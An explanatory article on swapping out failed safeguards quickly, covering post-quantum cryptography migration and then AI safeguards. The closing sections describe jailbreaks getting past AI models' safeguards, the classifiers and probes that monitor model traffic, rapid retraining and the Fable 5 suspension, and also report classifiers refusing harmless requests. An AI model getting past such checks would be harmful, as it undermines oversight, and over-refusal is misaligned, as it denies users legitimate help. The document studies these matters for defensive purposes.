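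Switching to ML-DSA-44 would more than double the data sent on most new connections to Cloudflare that use QUIC, a protocol common in browsers. Cloudflare's servers send a median of only 8.1 kilobytes on these connections, though a few very large transfers raise the average to 583 kilobytes. Researchers at Amazon argued in 2024 that the extra handshake time matters less than it seems because a typical connection carries hundreds of kilobytes, but Cloudflare's measurements suggest otherwise for its own network. Cloudflare concedes that bytes are only a rough guide to what users notice, though on a weak mobile signal the extra data could make the connection time out.

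Cloudflare and Chrome's developers have been working on a new kind of certificate, the Merkle Tree Certificate, which avoids most of this overhead. The authority signs a large batch of certificates together, and the server usually sends a proof of under 800 bytes that its certificate belongs to the batch. The server must still send its own public key and sign the handshake. With ML-DSA-44, the proof, key and signature total roughly 4,500 bytes, less than a third of the total for ordinary certificates.

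Without such a saving, Cloudflare expects the vast majority of operators to leave post-quantum signatures off. That would be risky, because faults like those that delayed key exchange would then appear only once a quantum computer was close, when there might be too little time to fix them. But an individual operator is hard to blame, since the bank would have to slow down every customer's connection now to prevent an attack that nobody can carry out yet.

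Progress in 2026 has come mainly where fewer parties have to agree. For example, Cloudflare supports ML-DSA on its connections to origin servers, which don't involve browsers. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238* reports that its public DNS resolver, which looks up the network addresses of websites, now checks ML-DSA-44 signatures on the answers it receives. Cloudflare has also moved its target for full post-quantum security to 2029, according to its *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. For public websites, meeting that target would require browsers to stop accepting RSA and ECDSA certificates within about three years, whereas earlier retirements of this kind took about ten.

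## What happens when an algorithm must be replaced at short notice?

Browsers and certificate authorities could take ten years to retire earlier algorithms because those algorithms mostly resisted attack in the meantime. Suppose instead that the bank learns on a Monday that attackers can break both the key exchange and the signatures on its website. If it replaces both by Friday, its customers' new connections are safe again. But an eavesdropper who recorded last month's connections can still break the old key exchange in those recordings and decrypt them, whatever the bank changes on its servers.

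The outlook for signatures is better. A forged signature in a handshake works only if a browser accepts it, so an attacker gains nothing if browsers drop the old algorithm in time. He also can't impersonate a bank in a conversation that has already ended. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that protocols have adopted ML-KEM faster than ML-DSA because protecting traffic from later decryption is more urgent.

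### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old algorithm. Some data will be exposed too early if

x + y > z.

Suppose the bank's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 7 years, and the old algorithm is broken in year 12. The gap is then 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years. The bank sends its last message under the old algorithm in year 7. That message must stay secret until year 17, but attackers can read it from year 12. Messages sent before year 2 are safe because their 10 years end before the break. Those sent between years 2 and 7 are exposed for up to 5 years.

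For signatures that matter only during a connection, x is zero. The same bank would finish replacing these signatures five years before the break, as long as everyone who checks them has also stopped accepting the old algorithm.

Crypto-agility shortens y, the time needed to migrate. If the bank could migrate in two years, it would close the gap. But crypto-agility can't change x, the time the messages must stay secret, and if the break comes without warning, z, the time left before it, is zero. Even an instant replacement would then leave ten years of recorded messages exposed. The bank could protect them only by acting beforehand, for example by using a second algorithm alongside the first.

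The inequality can't be applied exactly, because nobody knows z. An attacker who finds a break may keep it secret, so z can run out years before the break is made public. x also varies widely between kinds of data, so the bank should do the sum separately for each. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while the blog's writer doesn't care who can read his Amazon purchases by then.

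### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity cards within months. The chip on each card holds two private keys, one for logging in to websites and one for signing documents. Estonians use the cards for banking, taxes, prescriptions and voting, and the signatures have the same legal force as handwritten ones.

On 30 August researchers warned the Estonian authorities about the cards issued since October 2014. Matúš Nemec, Marek Sýs and three colleagues had found a flaw in a software library from Infineon, the chip's manufacturer. Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip, so the library took a shortcut when it generated RSA keys. Every prime it produced had the form

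p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where "mod M" means the remainder on division by M. For a 2048-bit key, M was always the product of the first 126 primes, and only k and a were random. Together they supplied about 300 random bits, whereas a properly chosen prime of that size has about a thousand.

An attacker doesn't have to guess all 300 bits, which would be infeasible. Don Coppersmith had shown in 1996 how to factor an RSA modulus once roughly half the bits of one prime are known, and the researchers found a way to get that much information from a shorter guess. They needed at most about 20 billion guesses per key. Each took about a fifth of a second to test, so testing them all would take some 140 years on one processor core. A thousand rented cores could do it in about seven weeks, for an estimated $20,000 to $40,000 per key. Anyone could also tell almost instantly from a public key whether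 the faulty library had made it.

The flaw affected about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonia first closed its public directory of the cards' public keys, because an attacker needs the public key to begin an attack. For a longer-term solution, engineers used the chip's existing support for elliptic-curve signatures, which did not use the faulty code. Their update made each card generate new keys on the curve P-384 and store new certificates for them. Owners could install it at home with a card reader or go to a police office.

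The update became available to the public at the end of October, shortly before the researchers published the details of their attack. On the night of 3 November the government suspended the certificates of every affected card that still had its old keys. Owners of those cards couldn't log in or sign until they had updated, although the cards remained valid as proof of identity. The update service couldn't handle everyone at once, so for the first weekend it served about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors. The state revoked the remaining old certificates at the start of April 2018. By then owners had updated nearly 500,000 cards, including most of those regularly used online, and the authorities knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

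Estonia had a working replacement about two months after the warning, whereas SHA-256 took more than five years to spread. Estonia could move faster because the state issued all the cards, knew who held them and could switch off the old certificates on a date it chose. It was also lucky that the chip supported more than RSA. Otherwise, it would have had to manufacture and hand out 760,000 new cards. The high cost of attacking each key also gave it time.

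However, the second algorithm was not completely ready. The cards had not been using it, so people needed new software on their computers, and website operators had to make sure their sites could accept the new certificates. The update also replaced the old private key, so cardholders first had to decrypt any files that depended on it. The update did not protect encrypted files that someone had already copied.

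### Using two algorithms at once

Estonia's second algorithm was a spare, which came into use after the first one failed. A hybrid uses both from the start, so it can protect traffic that an eavesdropper recorded before anyone knew of the failure. The two machines run two key exchanges, get a secret from each, and calculate

K = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ context).

The key-derivation function (KDF) turns its input into keys that look random. The context identifies the protocol and the conversation, so an attacker can't combine parts of two handshakes. In X25519MLKEM768, s₁ is the 32-byte secret from ML-KEM and s₂ is the 32-byte secret from X25519. TLS mixes in the transcript hash when it derives the keys. An eavesdropper who breaks X25519 learns s₂ but still has to guess all 256 bits of s₁.

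For signatures, the signer signs with both algorithms, and the verifier must accept the result only if both signatures are valid. If it accepted either one alone, the pair would be only as strong as the weaker algorithm. The remote-login program OpenSSH has a key type that combines ML-DSA-44 with the elliptic-curve algorithm Ed25519 in this way.

The case for hybrids is based largely on what happened to SIKE, a post-quantum key exchange. Its security depended on how hard it is to find a chain of maps, called isogenies, between two elliptic curves. Its keys were about 330 bytes long, much shorter than ML-KEM's. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried it on real TLS connections, always paired with X25519. Quantum Computing Report lists it as a candidate in the fourth round of NIST's selection process, a round that began in July 2022.

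SIKE was broken less than a month into that round. To make their calculations agree, the two sides had to publish where the secret map sent certain points on the curve. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven realised that they could use those points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the private key. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, and the largest in less than a day. Longer keys would not have prevented the attack. If the 2019 trial had used SIKE alone, anyone who had recorded the traffic could now decrypt it on an ordinary computer. The break exposed none of that traffic because the trial also used X25519.

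### Objections to hybrids

A hybrid needs more code than a single algorithm, and the code that combines the two algorithms can have faults. Some engineers also object that a hybrid commits everyone to a second migration, to remove X25519 from every system once quantum computers can break it and it no longer adds security. The objection about complexity seems stronger for signatures, where a hybrid may complicate every certificate and every program that checks one. In TLS key exchange, X25519 adds 32 bytes in each direction, and most software already contains it. The second migration wouldn't be urgent, since a useless extra secret does no harm, and the bank could remove X25519 during an ordinary upgrade.

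National agencies have disagreed for years about whether to pair post-quantum algorithms with conventional ones. Those of Germany and France recommend these hybrids, except for signatures built only from hash functions, which they trust on their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre regards hybrids as a temporary measure and has warned about the cost of migrating twice. NIST leaves the choice to users and has published guidelines on building a hybrid key exchange securely. The NSA, which sets the rules for US national security systems, preferred ML-KEM and ML-DSA alone.

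On 2 December 2026 the NSA relaxed its position in a new advisory, which told operators who need a hybrid to follow the IETF's specification covering X25519MLKEM768. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes this as a sign of haste, because that hybrid is the most widely available post-quantum method today.

### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

The advisory came during a confusing week. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that people were mixing up some published results about post-quantum algorithms with separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use.

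The results Anthropic published on 30 November concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. A structured lattice follows an algebraic pattern, so a few numbers can describe a large part of the grid, which keeps keys short. ML-KEM-768, which uses structured lattices, has a public key of 1,184 bytes. FrodoKEM-976, a comparable method that uses unstructured lattices, which lack such a pattern, needs more than 15,000 bytes.

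Anthropic's attack exploits the pattern. For a lattice with a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, a quantum computer would need about

n^(O(log n))

steps. Here O(log n) means some constant times the logarithm of n. Researchers call this quasi-polynomial. It grows much more slowly than the exponential cost they had expected, so making n larger adds much less security than they thought.

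The formula is a poor guide to the cost of attacking real keys, because it leaves out very large constants. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers, estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Both standards fix n at 256, so if the exponent were exactly the base-2 logarithm of n, the attack would take an alarmingly low 256^8, or 2^64, steps. The standards also gain strength by adding components, not by increasing n.

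CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the older ones. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and advises users to pick the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems in which any one scheme can be replaced quickly. Anthropic reported no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for using unstructured lattices.

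NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Ryan advised people who already use these algorithms to do nothing for now, arguing that a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys or cipher suites is a greater danger than the attack. That seems right for the lattice results alone, because most users have nothing better to change to, and the bank would be more likely to break its own connections than to prevent an attack.

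### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They didn't name the algorithms and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration at once. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advisory asks operators to list their public-key algorithms, move to TLS 1.3 and decide what to do with equipment that can't be updated. Earlier rules required new purchases for these systems to use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027.

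People outside the government had to infer the rest from the NSA's wording. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. These include P-256 and X25519, which protect most of the web. Where ML-DSA isn't available yet, the NSA suggests P-384 or 3072-bit RSA for root certificates. Valsorda infers that someone has found an attack on 256-bit curves, and that it runs on ordinary computers, since nobody has reported a sudden advance in quantum ones.

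There is also a more ordinary explanation. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't describe these algorithms as weakened, and that the NSA doesn't currently approve any of them for national security systems. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving an algorithm off its list doesn't imply a judgment about it.

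Valsorda's reading still seems more likely. The NSA accepts that some old systems may need 2048-bit RSA, which has about 112 bits of strength, yet it makes no such exception for P-256, which is supposed to have 128. Soghoian reports two further hints. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken.

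Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if an attack takes fewer steps than it should, even if the attack is still far from practical. If P-256 had 100 bits of strength instead of 128, an attack would take 268 million times fewer steps, but almost no one could carry it out. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, expects the actual strength to be significantly below 128 bits but acknowledges that no public paper gives a figure.

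The uncertainty makes it hard to decide how fast to move. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and take important systems down. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the advisory a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. NIST wants organisations to accelerate their migrations aggressively, starting with critical systems. According to Soghoian, it will soon bring forward the dates for withdrawing the older algorithms.

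Customers whose browsers already use X25519MLKEM768 with the bank are at much less risk. Designers kept X25519 in that hybrid in case ML-KEM failed, but if Valsorda is right, ML-KEM is now protecting those connections from a weakness in X25519. Nobody had to predict which algorithm would weaken first. Someone who recorded X25519-only connections in 2023 may be able to read them without waiting for a quantum computer, and the bank can't prevent that now.

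Signatures are again the harder part, because a forged P-256 certificate would work until browsers stopped accepting that curve. Valsorda now considers post-quantum signatures urgent as well, and suggests RSA-3072 or P-384 as a stopgap in private systems that can't use ML-DSA yet.

### Standards that could fail together

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on structured lattices, so one discovery about these lattices could weaken both. An organisation that had adopted the two for key exchange and signatures would then have to replace all its public-key cryptography again, perhaps in a hurry. Anthropic's attack is not such a discovery, but it exploits exactly the structure that the two standards share. FN-DSA, a third signature algorithm that NIST has chosen, also uses structured lattices, so it would be a poor backup.

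These are the main alternatives:

| Algorithm | Use | Mathematics | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | NIST standard since August 2024 |
| HQC | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | NIST standard unfinished |
| Classic McEliece | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | In an ISO standard since July 2026 |

NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a fallback based on different mathematics in case ML-KEM proved vulnerable, according to CyberInsider's *NIST selects HQC as a backup post quantum encryption algorithm*. HQC hides a message by adding errors that only the holder of the private key can correct. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* reported that a draft standard was due in early 2026 and the final version in 2027. But Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*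 (2026) found that NIST's transition report of October 2026 still listed the standard as under development and included no plans for another key exchange backup.

A company that promotes Classic McEliece announced in *Post-Quantum's Algorithm* (2026) that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had added the algorithm to its standard for public-key encryption. The method dates from 1978 and has resisted attack very well. But its public keys are very long, so it suits a VPN whose administrator installs the keys once much better than a browser that frequently connects to new websites.

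SLH-DSA is ready to use, but its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA. Federal agencies may choose either. The NSA doesn't approve SLH-DSA for national security systems, although it allows other hash-based signatures for software and firmware. Bureaucracy Times adds that in December 2024 the NSA had no plans to adopt NIST's later post-quantum standards. If that is still its position, national security systems will have no approved fallback for key exchange even after NIST finishes HQC. The policy is simple, but it looks hard to defend after November's results. CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more designs of different kinds, even if they are less efficient.

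### What makes a backup ready

A backup algorithm must use different mathematics from the original, but that isn't enough. SIKE was about as different from ML-KEM as a candidate could be, but it was far weaker. A backup is only worth having if cryptographers have attacked it for a long time without much success. Hash functions and older codes meet this test better than newer, more elegant ideas. Until HQC is finished, the most practical backup for key exchange is the conventional half of a hybrid. It would protect the bank if someone broke ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, but not against a large quantum computer. If 256-bit curves are weaker than expected, the bank could use a hybrid of ML-KEM-1024 and P-384.

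The backup also has to be in place before the failure. This matters most for devices that accept only signed updates. Suppose the bank's card terminals check every update with ML-DSA and someone learns to forge ML-DSA signatures. The manufacturer can send an update that installs a new algorithm, but an attacker can also send a forged update that the terminals will accept. The terminals therefore need a second public key, for an unrelated algorithm, from the day they leave the factory. An SLH-DSA public key can be as short as 32 bytes, so it takes almost no space to store, and the long signature adds little to a download of several megabytes.

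People also have to use the backup regularly, so that they find faults before they depend on it. For example, HQC's public key is about 4,500 bytes long at the security level of ML-KEM-768, so a browser's first message would fill at least four packets, and some servers still fail when it fills two. Browser makers could discover those faults by offering HQC to a small share of their users as soon as the standard is published. If they wait until ML-KEM has to be replaced, they will be repairing servers while attackers record the traffic. The terminal manufacturer can practise more easily, by signing every update with both algorithms and having the terminals check both signatures.

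Each reserve adds code to maintain, so the bank can't have one for everything. It should begin with data that must stay secret for decades and devices whose updates depend on a single signature algorithm, because a late replacement would help least in these cases.

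## What would it take to replace an AI system's safeguards quickly?

A card terminal can carry a spare signature algorithm because the algorithm is a separate part that the rest of the software uses through a fixed interface. Only some safeguards on AI systems are separate parts. Suppose the bank adds an assistant to its website to answer customers' questions. The replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. An AI company runs the model on its own servers and charges the bank to use it. The company has also added safeguards, which are measures to keep people from using the model for harm, such as writing malicious software. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards.

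Developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours in April 2026 to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on many kinds of request. RSA users had years of warning before each key length became too short, but an AI developer may not learn that a safeguard has failed until the day somebody publishes the jailbreak.

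### From trained behaviour to access limits

How fast a developer can respond depends on how easily the safeguard can be separated from the model. The table lists safeguards from least to most separable, and its times are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What the developer changes | Time needed | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | The model itself | Days to months | Everything the model does |
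| Separate classifiers | The classifier and its training examples | Days to weeks | What it blocks, rightly and wrongly |
| Written policy read at run time | The text | Minutes, plus testing | Its verdicts on known examples |
| Account monitoring and access limits | Settings and account rules | Minutes to hours | Whether the limits apply everywhere |

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. The same weights determine everything else the model does, so nobody can replace the refusals on their own. Training that makes the model stricter about malicious software might also make it refuse a customer who asks how to recognise a fraudulent email. If the model's own conduct is the problem, the developer may have to hold back the whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS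 News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

A classifier is a smaller AI model that reads the request, the reply or both, and blocks whatever looks harmful. The developer can retrain it without changing the main model. A written policy is easier to change than a classifier, because a model reads the text afresh each time. Developers already use such text to update models in other ways. For example, Willison (2026) reproduces a notice in the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that covers events after the model's training and how to answer questions about them.

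Access limits work outside the model. The developer can ban an account, ask for proof of identity or switch the model off. It has to see what people are doing before it can decide whom to ban, so Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic says this policy hurts it with customers.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

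Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a way to build classifiers that developers can retrain for new dangers:

1. Staff write a constitution, a list of the kinds of content to permit and to restrict.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies of each kind.
3. Software adds variations, such as translations and paraphrases.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples and on ordinary harmless text. One checks the request. The other checks the reply as the model writes it, and can stop it partway.

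Staff can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and repeating the other steps. The researchers did this when they replaced their prototype with classifiers built on a smaller model, using a new constitution about chemical weapons.

They had first invited 405 people to attack the prototype by trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person's apparent success was due to a fault in the software around the classifier, so a retest has to cover the system as customers will use it, not just the new classifier.

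The prototype refused too many harmless requests, but the later version was more practical. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. The protected model needed 23.7% more computing, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. If the bank's assistant received 100,000 questions a day, that would mean 380 extra refusals a day.

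A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had found weaknesses in this design. They replaced it in three stages. The first replacement judged each reply together with the request. In the second, a classifier that needed little computation picked out suspicious conversations and passed them to a more accurate one. In the third, a probe took over the job of picking out suspicious conversations. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates while it writes, so it adds almost no computation.

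| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| Request and reply judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

The cost certainly fell. The last failure rate is less certain, because it comes from one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, over 1,736 hours of testing. A serious failure was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the 2025 design's rate, the testers would have found 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

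The probe also gave the developers a second safeguard with different weaknesses. The probe and a classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two classifiers were, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. This resembles a hybrid of two algorithms, but the guarantee is much weaker. An eavesdropper has to break both halves of a hybrid key exchange, whereas one badly wrong score can outweigh a correct one in the average. The classifier also checks only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious.

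The probe takes the least compute of the safeguards in the table, but it is also one of the harder ones to carry over to a new model. It is fitted to the internal numbers of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe whenever the model changes, whereas a classifier that reads ordinary text can, in principle, guard any model that produces text.

### Policies that a model reads as text

An ordinary classifier infers the rules it applies from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. If the rules change, somebody has to label new examples and train it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that instead take a written policy along with the content to judge, and return a verdict with their reasoning.

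Suppose a regulator forbids the bank's assistant from recommending individual shares. With one of these models as a filter, the bank could add a paragraph to its policy that afternoon. It would still need to test the new paragraph on past conversations before using it, because the paragraph might also block a customer who only asks what her own shares are worth.

OpenAI was already using a similar internal tool, which lets it change policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some launches, this checking used up to 16% of total compute.

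The drawbacks are cost and accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. These scores understate how accurate the models are on a single policy, because the test gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, so it suggests training one for the more complex risks.

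A developer could use the two methods in sequence, writing a policy on the first day to block a newly discovered kind of misuse and using it while training a faster and more accurate classifier. OpenAI doesn't describe this exact sequence, but both methods exist.

### Learning from the first failures

A developer usually has only a few examples of a new jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough to repair a filter that checks requests. They gave five repair methods one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar examples for each kind, and the best method retrained the filter on these.

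Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. If half of the attacks of each type had succeeded before, 0.2% of the original type and 3.2% of the altered versions would still succeed. The filter blocked hardly any more harmless requests than before.

These results are encouraging, but the models are now old, and the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the repaired filter and keep trying. The experiment also assumed that somebody would spot each successful jailbreak. Retraining a filter in a day is of little use if the developer needs three months to find out that it has failed. In cryptography, a researcher who breaks a standard algorithm normally publishes the result, but people who find jailbreaks often have no comparable way to tell those who could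 fix them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. Anthropic has opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone may use without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it covers only cybersecurity.

### Response time in a safety case

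A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer uses classifiers, refusal training, identity checks and account bans. It also pays for reported jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

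The argument treats safeguards as a source of delay. Let p(t) be a novice's chance of success after working for time t with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes him an extra time E, his chance with the protected model is given by

p_protected(t + E) = p(t).

Suppose an attacker would have a 2% chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected model, and the safeguards delay him by 20 days. He then reaches that 2% chance on day 50, if he hasn't given up. The developer estimates E by paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards and recording how long they take. It combines the result with estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a successful attack would do. The total expected damage must stay below a fixed limit.

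A jailbreak that anyone can copy reduces E to almost nothing. The risk takes time to rise, because each novice still has weeks or months of other work to do. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, and with their example figures the risk crossed the limit three months later. Their safety case therefore includes the claim that the developer will correct the problem within one month of identifying it. If the developer can't repair the safeguards in time, it restricts access to the assistant.

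The claim can be written much like Mosca's inequality. If d is the time needed to notice the failure, r the time needed to respond, and m the time until the risk crosses the limit, the developer needs

d + r < m.

If r is one month and m is three, the developer has up to two months to notice a jailbreak. It can shorten d by rewarding people who report jailbreaks, and r by making its safeguards easy to replace. It has much less control over m, which depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues say that one month is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and leave such cases as an open problem. Some cyberattacks might be that quick.

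Clymer and colleagues stress that their figures are only illustrations, and an actual developer would have to defend its own. But the structure makes replacement speed part of the evidence for safety. A developer that claims it can respond within a month should be able to show that it has done so, and Clymer and colleagues recommend practising before release. Even a perfect response can't take back answers the model has already given, and a new key exchange has the same limit.

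### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security specialists. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

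Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

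The technical repair took at most 19 days, since that period also included negotiation. The result of more than 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The tradeoff was that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the system softens this by telling the user about the block and sending the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For the bank, a weaker answer is usually better than none, so a fallback model lets a developer make its filter strict in an emergency.

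Anthropic can also make a classifier stricter by widening what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests blocked as a precaution. It launched Fable 5 with this margin so wide that the classifier blocked almost every biology question. It then spent several weeks on a planned replacement. Staff rewrote the constitution, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests now go to the fallback model. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

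People disagreed about whether the June jailbreak justified a suspension. Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new because less capable models could find the same software flaws. CNAS writes that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the severity was still disputed two weeks later. It wants a standing process that matches the response to the risk, with responses ranging from a repair to identity checks to cutting off public access. Whoever was right about the June jailbreak, that seems better than writing a separate order for each case.

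In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score is higher the more a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, the more tasks it works on, the less effort it takes to use and the easier it is to find. Reviewers may also raise the score if no repair is likely soon, so the same jailbreak can count as more severe when the safeguard it defeats is hard to replace. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

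### Six requirements

Put together, the cryptographic cases and the AI ones suggest six requirements for replacing a safeguard quickly. Four of them describe things that some developers or their partners already did by 2026:

- A stable interface, so that one safeguard can take another's place without changes to the programs around it. Mozilla.ai, a sister company of Firefox's maker, offers a library for this. Its page on *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows how the library converts that model's verdict into an output format that other safeguards share.
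- A second safeguard with different weaknesses, in constant use. Anthropic's probe and classifier meet this in part, as do its monitoring and account controls, which don't depend on either.
- A retest of the whole system before the replacement takes over, including harmless requests. CAISI's tests in June are an example.
- Authority to suspend access in the meantime. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an incident in July.

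The other two are inferences from cryptography, and there is little public evidence that AI companies meet them. One is a record of which safeguard version protects each deployment. When a jailbreak appears, the developer needs to know which customers still have the vulnerable classifier, just as the bank needs to know which programs contain ML-KEM. Microsoft's catalogue page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists that model as version 2, but a catalogue doesn't show who is using which version, or with what policy text. The policy text should have its own version number, because changing it can alter the verdicts as much as changing the model.

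The last requirement is a list of every place the model runs. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. If Anthropic ever has to replace a safeguard while the model stays online, customers on any platform it forgets or updates late will keep using the model with the old safeguard.

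Authority to suspend is probably the weakest of the four existing practices. In June, a government made the decision without a settled process for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's grading of companies' safety practices, found that the companies' published safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. Suspension makes a slow repair tolerable. If a named person can switch off a model within an hour, then r in the inequality is an hour, and the developer loses customers during the weeks of retraining but the risk doesn't increase. If nobody is sure who may decide, r also includes the time it takes to settle that.

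### Hosted models and released weights

Safeguards on a hosted model are much easier to replace than algorithms on the web, where a bank's servers and its customers' browsers had to support old and new algorithms side by side for years. A company that hosts its own model can install a new classifier on its servers overnight, and every customer gets it with the next request. The company's servers don't have to negotiate with customers' software over which version to use, and there is no old version that an attacker could force them to use instead. Signal has similar control over its messaging protocol, but still has to wait for people to update the app on their phones.

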